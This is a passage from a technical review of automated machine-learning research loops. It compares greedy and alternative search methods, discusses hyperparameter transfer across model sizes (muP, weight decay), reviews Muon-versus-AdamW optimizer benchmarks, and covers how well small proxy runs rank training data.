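The cause of the reversals is uncertain because the dataset and the model size changed together. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, which could make methods that reduce memorisation more useful. A model with almost four times as many parameters can also memorise more easily. Safdar and Saadeldin add that the phases differed in how they trained and evaluated models. This was also only one run of one agent, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen.

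Any method that chose settings by their CIFAR-10 scores would have favoured the same ones, so greedy acceptance did not create these reversals. But the workflow made the reversals last longer, because the agent kept the old settings in the incumbent and retested them only after a person told it to retune.

### Greedy search against its rivals

If greedy acceptance did great harm, methods that keep several programs or return to earlier ones should clearly beat it. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It tested 30 harnesses, which are sets of rules for deciding which earlier program a language model should modify next. The tests covered four models and three mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a given space, and used more than 3.1 million model outputs.

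The baseline was greedy. It always modified the best program so far, generated several new versions and scored them all. The other harnesses added features one at a time:

- choosing among several of the best programs;
- sometimes picking any earlier program at random;
- searching a tree of earlier programs, with a bonus for neglected branches;
- evolving several populations in parallel.

Each harness had the same budget of model outputs as the baseline and ran five times on each of the 12 combinations of model and problem. Gupta and colleagues compared its best result with the best of five baseline runs, which they drew repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100.

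The strongest alternative to purely greedy search picked a random earlier program 20% of the time and was otherwise greedy. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023, which would normally count as significant. But it was the best of many harnesses, and correcting for the number of harnesses raised the p-value to 0.678. The most elaborate evolutionary harnesses did worst.

This result does not show that all the methods are equally good. Random exploration helped two of the four models on one geometry problem and did worse on other combinations of model and problem. With only five runs per combination, the study could also have missed a modest general benefit.

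Gupta and colleagues also asked whether early progress in a search predicts its final result. After 10% of the steps, the rank correlation between current and final scores was between 0 and 0.47, depending on the model and problem. After 50%, it was above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 model-problem combinations. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a search keeps its best score, so the final score can't be worse than the current one.

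They used this pattern to divide the budget better. One schedule started 12 searches with different harnesses and cut them to five, then two, then one at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. It reached an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete greedy searches on the same budget. The researchers calculated these figures by resampling runs they had already completed.

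"Early" here refers to the number of candidates tried. Every candidate received its full evaluation, so the correlation is not evidence that results after five minutes of training predict results after two hours.

An early lead in a search does not always last. In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) ran four search methods for 500 evaluations on each of 12 software-optimisation tasks. Beam search, which keeps and extends several leading programs, repeatedly started fastest, but tree search and evolutionary search often caught up with it or overtook it. No method was the most efficient on every task.

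*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 machine-learning research tasks, which are closer to model training than mathematical puzzles and software speed are. Six agents using the same language model each made 100 attempts on them. The score was the improvement on held-out test data as a share of the metric's full range. Greedy autoresearch averaged 0.192, and the best agent, a complex tree search, averaged 0.193.

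The scores behind these averages differ greatly from task to task. On a privacy task, the greedy agent scored 0.575 and the tree search 0.482. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the greedy agent scored 0.003 and the tree search 0.113. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often small edits helped, and found that the greedy agent ranked first where they often did and sixth where they rarely did. They then built an agent that starts greedily and develops several branches once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, but they designed and tested it on the same 18 tasks.

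The evidence from Karpathy's own program is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that a simple sequential search ranked second overall with both of the language models they tested, but Qu and Lu improved on the plain loop by having a language model write new search rules while the loop was running. One rule kept a list of recent changes to avoid, and another made the agent explore settings it had neglected. With 30 five-minute trials per search, the plain loop lowered BPB by 0.009 on average. The full system lowered it by 0.045 on average, but the gains in its three searches were uneven, at 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports that an agent working alone levelled off at about 0.956 BPB, while a search guided by a model that predicts the value of candidates reached 0.934.

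### What a better search method could remove

These improvements are in search-run scores, not in target runs. Let $L_T(p)$ be the target-run loss of program $p$. Let $p_G$ be the program that greedy search finds, $p_S$ the one with the best true search-run score, and $p_T$ the one that is best in the target run. The loss from using the loop is then

$$L_T(p_G)-L_T(p_T)=\underbrace{L_T(p_G)-L_T(p_S)}_{\text{incomplete search}}+\underbrace{L_T(p_S)-L_T(p_T)}_{\text{wrong score}}.$$

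A perfect search method would find $p_S$, which would remove the first part. It could discover the combination of a high rate and a long warmup, and it would retest ideas that failed on an earlier program. It could not reduce the second part, which depends only on how the programs rank in search runs and in target runs.

In the example with six and eight layers, greedy search finds the program with the best search-run score. The whole loss of 0.005 BPB comes from selecting on that score, so backtracking or more exploration would not reduce it. Chavarro Polania's experiment is consistent with this, since random search chose the same six layers and small batch as greedy search.

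The first part can even be negative. A loop that never tried cutting the model to six layers would keep the original program and do better in the target run, scoring 0.960 instead of 0.965. A more powerful search is more likely to find such a cut. The extra gains Qu and Lu report could therefore come from both generally useful changes and changes that exploit the five-minute limit.

Keeping several programs is still useful if the search uses a longer run to pick the winner. Chavarro Polania's eight-layer model ranked third at ten minutes and first after a day. Keeping several programs might have saved it, but not if the search had picked the winner by the ten-minute score.

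## Carrying optimizers and hyperparameters from small to large models

Most search runs use a smaller model than the target run, and settings that suit a small model can be wrong for a large one even when both train on the same text. The usual remedy is *hyperparameter transfer*, in which a researcher tunes the settings on a small model, rescales them by a formula, and uses them in the large model without further tuning. If the formula is wrong, a good change can look bad in the target run.

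### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j,$$

where $n$ is the width. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Standard programs therefore draw the weights with variance $1/n$, which keeps $y$ at about the same size in narrow and wide models.

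The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the input. The $n$ small changes therefore add up rather than cancel, and $y$ changes in proportion to $\eta n$. In a model four times as wide, the same learning rate changes each output about four times as much per step, so the narrow model's best rate is too high.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that, in small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one, if training did not fail altogether.

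The paper's remedy is the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, a set of rules under which each layer's outputs change by about the same amount per step at any width. When width grows by some factor, μP with Adam divides the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by that factor and leaves the embeddings' learning rate unchanged. It also starts the output weights at smaller values than usual.

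Suppose that a learning rate of 0.004 is best at a width of 512 and that the target model has a width of 2,048. If μP and the ordinary rules agree at 512, they give these settings for the larger model:

| Setting | Width 512 | Width 2,048, ordinary | Width 2,048, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
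| Initial standard deviation, hidden weights | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Initial standard deviation, output weights | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

Lowering a single shared learning rate would therefore not be enough, because the embeddings would learn too slowly. *Tensor Programs V* reports that very wide models under the ordinary rules, even with a tuned learning rate, did worse than μP models of the same width.

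μP promises a large saving. The researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model. This shows that the copied settings were better than the ones OpenAI had used, though not that they were the best available. The promise also has limits. The paper lists dropout and weight decay among the settings that do not transfer, and it supports transfer across depth, batch size and training time only with experiments, not with theory.

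Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied a wider set of rules, which also covers depth, batch size and training length, to the results of an automated search. An evolutionary program tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other settings separately for 13 types of layer in a model of 50 million parameters. A model of that size with one shared value for each setting needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. When the researchers carried the settings over, without further tuning, to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speedup fell from 2.3 to 1.32.

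### Weight decay changes the rule

AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Once this shrinkage balances the growth caused by the updates, each update changes the weights by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so late in training only the product $\eta\lambda$ matters.

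In the example above, μP divides $\eta$ by four. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative size of late updates falls by half. If the researcher also multiplies $\lambda$ by four, the product $\eta\lambda$ does not change, and late updates are as large in the wide model as in the narrow one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that only the second option works, even though it contradicts what μP prescribes.

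Their measurements explain why. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. In language models this was true only briefly at the start of training. After that the factor was close to one at every width, so wide models no longer needed smaller relative updates. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP works mainly as an extra warmup for wide models, and they were able to largely replace it with stronger warmup schedules. A short run spends a larger share of its time in this early phase, so it can seem to confirm a scaling rule that fails in longer training.

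The rule changes again if the amount of data grows with the model. A model twice as wide has about four times as many parameters, and at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters it trains for about four times as many steps, so the same decay per step adds up to about four times as much. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with a constant product $\eta\lambda$ needed lower learning rates as they got wider, and that transfer became unreliable.

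### When tuning a small model pays off

For linear networks, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows. This is of little use if the rate gets close to that value only in models too large to tune. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast the rate has to converge.

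They compare a model of width $n$ with an infinitely wide one. Let $a_n$ be the difference between their best losses, and $b_n$ the difference between their best settings. Near the best setting the loss is roughly a parabola, so using the narrow model's setting in the infinitely wide model costs an amount $c_n$ proportional to $b_n^2$. Now suppose that

$$a_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad b_n \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

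Transfer is useful when tuning a small model and then training one large model gives a better result than tuning a medium-sized model directly with the same total compute. This holds if the penalty for a borrowed setting, $c_n$, shrinks faster as models grow than the benefit of further growth, $a_n$, which means $\beta > \alpha/2$.

If $\alpha = 0.5$, making the model four times as wide halves the remaining loss gap. If $\beta$ is also 0.5, the error in the hyperparameter setting halves, and the extra loss it causes falls to a quarter. Tuning on the small model then saves compute. If $\beta$ is only 0.25, the extra loss only halves, like the loss gap, and transfer has no lasting advantage over direct tuning.

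The condition seems to hold for a small Llama-style language model trained with Adam. The part of the loss that width can reduce fell with width $n$ as $n^{-0.52}$, and the learning rate chosen at width 128 remained nearly optimal up to width 2,048. The condition seems to fail for a two-layer network trained to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere. Even under μP, that network's best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, about as slowly as in the condition's borderline case.

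Ghosh and colleagues suggest that transfer works when a few directions of weight change in each layer account for most of the progress. In the Llama model, about 60 such directions gave nearly the same improvement at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. Wider models improved further through the many remaining directions, which were less sensitive to the learning rate. In the sphere task, low loss requires an enormous number of units, so narrow networks may be a poor guide to wide ones. This explanation rests on qualitative comparisons, because measuring the exponents in realistic models would take too much compute.

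It also implies that transfer can depend on what the score measures. In an image classifier, the best learning rate for the easiest quarter of the images hardly changed as the model got wider, but the best rate for the hardest 5% clearly fell. A loop that tunes on average loss may therefore choose a rate that is wrong for a target made up mostly of hard cases.

### Optimizers that looked faster on small models

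The best-documented advantages measured at small scale are those of new optimizers. AdamW adjusts the update for each weight separately, while Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Kron treat each layer's weights as a matrix and adjust its update as a whole. Muon, for example, makes the update about equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions do not dominate each step. Papers on new optimizers have commonly reported that these optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

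Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training lengths ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla budget of 20 tokens per parameter. They measured speedup in data. For each model size they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of tokens $D$,

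$$\hat L(D) = A\,D^{-B} + C,$$

and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

The researchers put much of their work into tuning. In six settings with up to about 500 million parameters, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold, much like a keep-or-discard loop with a margin. For another six settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. They then fitted formulas to the results to choose hyperparameter values for the largest model.

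No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. AdamW scored 67.15 on average and Muon scored 66.98. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind AdamW.

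Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger published speedups to weak baselines. Several earlier papers had compared their optimizers with AdamW in a training recipe taken from GPT-3. For a model of 100 million parameters, raising only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make a comparison fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts one of them at a disadvantage.

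Comparisons partway through training were also unreliable. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once while the learning rate was falling, and some methods that improved fastest at first soon levelled off. Among the matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Kron overtook Muon at eight times the Chinchilla budget. The speedups of these optimizers grew with more data but shrank with larger models, so a researcher who lengthens the test runs without enlarging the model could become too optimistic about the target run.

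### A different ranking and the effect of batch size

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare eleven optimizers and reached a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW that reduce noise in the updates, performed best on their largest ordinary model, which had 720 million parameters. A version of Muon did worse than both.

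Batch size affected how the optimizers ranked. On a 124-million-parameter model trained on the same total amount of text, MARS did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch but came second with 262,000. Lion and other methods that use only the sign of each update also improved greatly with the larger batch, because noise can easily flip a sign when the batch is small.

Wen and colleagues think that batch size explains much of the disagreement. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the rival study used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Noise is a greater problem in small batches, so methods that average it out help more there. The choice of batch size probably depended on hardware, since one team had 128 of Google's TPU chips and the other had mostly one to eight GPUs. An agent with a single GPU could therefore choose a different optimizer from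 a laboratory with a large cluster, even if both tune carefully.

Batch size cannot explain everything, because AdEMAMix and MARS still won when Semenov and colleagues trained 720-million-parameter models with batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues point to the settings in those runs, which used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 carried over from smaller models. Their own search at 520 million parameters generally found 0.004 to 0.008 to be best. They also tuned Muon's embedding layer separately, which improved Muon's results.

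### The case for lasting gains

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reply to the first version of the study by Wen and colleagues. They argue that the new optimizers seem to lose their advantage because researchers scale the hyperparameters incorrectly. Small errors matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% more compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide a real 1.4× speedup.

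The correct rule differs between optimizers. Under μP, Adam's learning rate in a hidden layer has to fall in proportion to width. Muon already controls the size of its updates, so for a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs its rate scales as

$$\eta \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}}.$$

With Muon, the learning rate stays the same if both dimensions of a weight matrix double. Applying Adam's scaling rule to Muon makes the updates too small in large models, and at least one earlier study did this.

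Qiu and colleagues copied the depths and widths of the models in the earlier study. By their way of counting, the models had 190 million, 380 million, 640 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The researchers tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, extensively on the smallest model only. For the larger models, they scaled each optimizer's learning rate by μP and lowered its weight decay per step in proportion to width.

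With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When the researchers instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speedups quickly disappeared as the models grew. In another test with the same model and data, they scaled both of Muon's settings as $1/\text{width}$, which works well for AdamW, and its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell from about 1.4 to below 1.1. To check the original rules, they doubled and halved the scaled settings on the larger models and found no improvement.

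| Study | Model sizes | Tokens per batch | Settings for larger models | Result for Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | At least 400,000 | Retuned up to 520 million, then a fitted formula | Speedup falls to 1.1 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 to 720 million | 16,000 to 2 million | Tuned at each size, guided by smaller models | Behind AdEMAMix and MARS at 720 million |
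| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 131,000 | Tuned at 190 million, then μP and scaled weight decay | Speedup stays near 1.4 |

This is strong evidence that scaling hyperparameters badly can erase an optimizer's real advantage, but weaker evidence that it did so in the earlier study, because Wen and colleagues did retune some settings as models and data grew. They retuned AdamW's weight decay, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate, since one weight decay had been good enough in all the small tests. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search only for AdamW. Muon's weight decay may therefore have been too high in the largest model, as Qiu and colleagues' rule would predict.

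The largest model in Qiu and colleagues' reply is only three times as wide as the smallest, and they warn that μP may need corrections when the width changes by more than a factor of ten. For SOAP and some versions of Shampoo, μP did not predict the right learning rate until they divided the weight matrices into blocks of fixed size or normalised the updates. They tested only one training length per model size and did not include AdEMAMix or MARS.

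Later work by three of the original sceptics supports the emphasis on settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of 1.4 instead of two to four. Hyperball runs began slightly behind and moved ahead only as the learning rate fell, so a loop that stopped them early would have rejected the method. Because Hyperball changes the optimizer, this result does not prove that ordinary Muon would have kept its lead with better settings.

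### Blaming the settings or the idea

When a change fails in a larger model, the idea may be sound but the settings wrong. Someone who removes Muon from a 1.4-billion-parameter run because it gains less than 10% may be giving up a 40% speedup that better settings would provide. In a search run, it is just as easy to accept a component that is no better than the old one, because the new component can win merely by suiting the current settings better.

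In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured both errors for a single change, a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. The models had between 1.9 and 15 million active parameters, and all 81 runs fitted on one GPU. At the smallest size, with both versions on the same settings, the change improved the result by 0.035 BPB, or a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned both versions, the gain was 0.0026 BPB, or a 1.03-fold saving. About 90% of the apparent improvement had come from a poor setting in the baseline.

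The trend with model size also depended on tuning. The next table shows the gains in BPB when Xin tuned the product of learning rate and weight decay but not the learning rate itself. This is why the first tuned gain is slightly larger than 0.0026.

| Active parameters | Gain at shared settings | Gain after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 |
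| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 |

At shared settings, the change appears to stop helping in large models, but after tuning it appears to become more useful. The second trend is uncertain because the two larger sizes had one seed each and some of the best settings lay outside the range that Xin tested. When Xin predicted the settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, the error raised BPB by 0.0014 for the baseline and 0.0020 for the change, which is a large part of the gain from the change.

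An agent that swaps in a new optimizer and runs it once at the old settings makes the first kind of comparison. Its log can contain both false successes and good ideas that it discarded without tuning them.

Anyone defending a change that fails on a large model can claim that better settings would have saved it, so the claim can't always excuse the failure. It is worth taking seriously if a rule fixed in advance predicts the better settings, as μP did in Qiu and colleagues' tests. If finding them requires a compute-heavy search on the full-size model, the small-scale result was of little practical use, even if the idea is good.

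Speedups measured in tokens can also overstate the time saved. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. After the same number of steps, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW through most of training at every size. But Muon's steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses first in wall-clock time. Qiu and colleagues did not count the optimizer's own computation, on the grounds that a good implementation makes it small, but in a loop with a fixed time budget that computation uses up part of the budget.

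### Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning

After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers *fine-tune* most language models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, asked whether Muon's advantage survives fine-tuning. They ran nearly 600 pretraining runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. For each pretrained model, they recorded how well it could learn the new task and how much it forgot.

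Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every amount of data. It was also better after fine-tuning when pretraining had been short, but AdamW overtook it with longer pretraining. For models fine-tuned on mathematical questions, this happened at 320 tokens per parameter with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 tokens per parameter with 600 million. The figures differed between datasets, but on all of them the change came earlier for larger models.

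AdamW still overtook Muon when Li and colleagues searched for the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning, instead of the lowest pretraining loss. They suggest that Muon's predictions become more fragile as data increases. They measure robustness as the gap between a model's score for the correct next token and its average score for the wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining, and AdamW had the higher ratio after long pretraining. Their proof of a similar trend supports the explanation only indirectly, because it covers a single update in a much simpler model and compares Muon with plain gradient descent rather than AdamW.

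A five-minute autoresearch run processes about four tokens per parameter, which is below all of these crossovers, so a loop that scored programs after fine-tuning would probably still choose Muon in runs this short. If the loop still scored programs by pretraining loss, longer runs and larger models would not correct the choice, because Muon had the lower pretraining loss even where AdamW produced the better fine-tuned model.

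## Ranking training data and model designs with small models

Rules such as μP specify how to change the learning rate as a model grows, but no such rule exists for choosing training text or layer designs. Developers therefore train a small model with each candidate and use the best candidate in the target run. This assumes that the candidates will rank in the same order at the larger scale, even if the gaps between them change.

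*Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this use of small experiments ubiquitous in language-model development. For instance, to mix several data sources, developers typically train small models on different mixtures, calculate the best weighting, and then train a large model on that mixture.

### Measuring agreement between small and large models

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an automated search that selected fine-tuning data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then tried seven of these selections, or *recipes*, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The same five recipes were the top five at both sizes.

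| Recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Rank | Score at 7 billion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ candidates and rank differences $d_i$, it is

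$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences here add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$.

*Decision accuracy* is the share of recipe pairs that the small model puts in the right order. Five recipes form ten pairs, and the small model gets seven right. It reverses recipes 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

Neither number measures how many points a developer would lose by picking the wrong recipe, which researchers call *regret*. Picking recipe 2, which ranked first on the small model, would lose only 0.02 points on the large model, while picking recipe 5, which ranked third, would lose 2.7.

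### How often small runs pick the better data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. It ranked the collections by the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how well smaller models predicted that ranking.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. Because the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, each of these runs used only about 2% of the target run's compute. But 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 were still ranked incorrectly.

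Prediction accuracy improved steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but it varied greatly between benchmarks. Tiny models gave useful predictions for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that gave better than trivial predictions were partly trained copies of the target models.

In this study, checkpoints from partway through training ranked the collections about as well as finished runs that had used the same compute. Every collection used the same learning-rate schedule, so the runs compared at any one checkpoint were either all finished or all unfinished.

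Ranking models at one size cannot predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions than ranking the small models with the same compute. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some collections.

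A small model that answers almost every question wrong may still give the right answers a higher probability when its training data are better. Using that probability as the small model's score raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%, but did not improve it on two mathematics benchmarks.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, went further with the same 25 collections. They ran small models on worked solutions and recorded how often the next token was among the model's top five predictions, giving more weight to common tokens. This score ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the target compute. However, it was the best of 80 scores they tried, so the winner's curse probably inflates the 85% figure.

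Their other results suggest that ranking models by loss alone, as autoresearch does, can be unreliable. Across 18 finished models from different families, loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance on hard reasoning tasks, compared with 0.81 for a combination of the new scores. Small models predict larger models' results more reliably when the target score is also a loss. In *Olmix* (2026), which compared data mixtures by average bits per byte, the results of proxy models with more than 15 million parameters correlated strongly with those of 1-billion-parameter models.

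### Why identical settings can be unfair

Researchers usually compare datasets by training the same model on each with the same learning rate, batch size and other settings. If $\ell(D,\lambda)$ is the validation loss after training on dataset $D$ with settings $\lambda$, this test compares $\ell(D,\lambda_0)$ at one fixed choice $\lambda_0$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that researchers should instead rank datasets by $\min_\lambda \ell(D,\lambda)$, the lowest loss each can reach with tuned settings, because in a company, one team recommends a dataset and another then tunes the training settings for it.

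A small change in $\lambda_0$ can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. They used two similar learning rates, both typical for a model of this size. DCLM had the better validation loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher rate.

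They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ the matrix of the validation loss's curvatures. A step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first-order term measures how well the training data move the model in a direction that improves it on the validation text. The second-order term measures how much the step loses by overshooting. The first term dominates at a very low learning rate, but the second grows with the square of the rate and can change the ranking at higher rates.

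Suppose, for example, that dataset A lowers the loss by $10\eta - 10{,}000\eta^2$ and dataset B by $9\eta - 5{,}000\eta^2$. These numbers are invented.

| Learning rate | Reduction with A | Reduction with B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00090 | 0.00085 | A |
| 0.0003 | 0.00210 | 0.00225 | B |
| Best for each (A 0.0005, B 0.0009) | 0.00250 | 0.00405 | B |

The order changes at a rate of 0.0002, so two researchers with similar, sensible settings could recommend different datasets.

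Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. They tested this on 23 data recipes, which differed in their mix of sources, quality filter and removal of repeated text. The models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned the large ones separately for every recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

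With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and a tuned larger model was below 0.75. With rates below $10^{-4}$, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. A very low rate raised the correlation between the 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model above 0.95. Choosing the recipe that ranked first at the standard rate, or the best of the top few, sometimes raised the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25.

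The one-step argument explains why rankings change with the learning rate, but not why the data that rank best at a very low rate should also be best after tuning. In the invented example, A ranks first at a very low rate, although B is much better once each dataset has its own best rate. Wang and colleagues found that, across the 23 recipes, a small model's loss at a very low rate correlated strongly with its loss after full tuning. They also proved a related result for random-feature models, in which only the output weights are trained. Language models' inner layers are trained too, so the evidence for the remedy is mainly experimental.

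*DataDecide* used fixed rules to choose the settings at every model size. Its 80% figure therefore measures how well small runs predict large runs whose settings were not tuned to their data. Wang and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to tuned models.

The same unfairness affects an experiment loop that changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. A new type of layer tested with the existing design's settings is at the same disadvantage as a new optimizer that nobody has retuned. Using a very low learning rate does not solve this in general, because an agent looking for faster training has to test the rates that people will actually use. Wang and colleagues regard the low rate as a stopgap until developers can tune data and settings together.

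### When the best mixture changes with scale

Even with perfect tuning, the best data for a short run may not be the best for a long one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) traces many such failures to scarce, high-quality text. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of such text and makes it 20% of the training data. A short run of 5 billion tokens uses 1 billion of them and repeats none. A long run of 500 billion tokens needs 100 billion, so the model trains on the whole source ten times. The short run cannot show how much value the text loses through repetition.

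The proposed remedy is to repeat the text as often in the proxy run as in the target run. In this example, the developer would give the proxy only 0.1 billion tokens of the scarce source, so that it also trains on them ten times. *Repetition Mismatch* warns that the prediction errors from ignoring repetition grow with model size and with the gap between proxy and target.

Model size can also change the best mixture. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models do best with more knowledge-heavy text and less mathematics and code. A loop that tuned the mixture on a small model would then include too much mathematics and code for a large one.

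The problem may be slight when the larger model is only about twice the size of the small one. *MergeMix* (2026) found a data mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it unchanged for a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a manually tuned mixture. The mixture was therefore useful for the larger model, but it may not have been the best one, because *MergeMix* did not search for the best mixture at that size.

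### Predicting full-scale effects at Meta

Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for proxies in an industrial study, *Predictable Scaling*. They tested proxies for Meta's recommendation models, which predict whether a user will click on an item or take a further action such as buying it. The researchers shrank the models and their training data, then used the small versions to predict how proposed changes to the architecture, input features or data would affect the full-size models.

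For a change $i$, they measured the relative gap

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\ell_i-\ell_0}{\ell_0},$$

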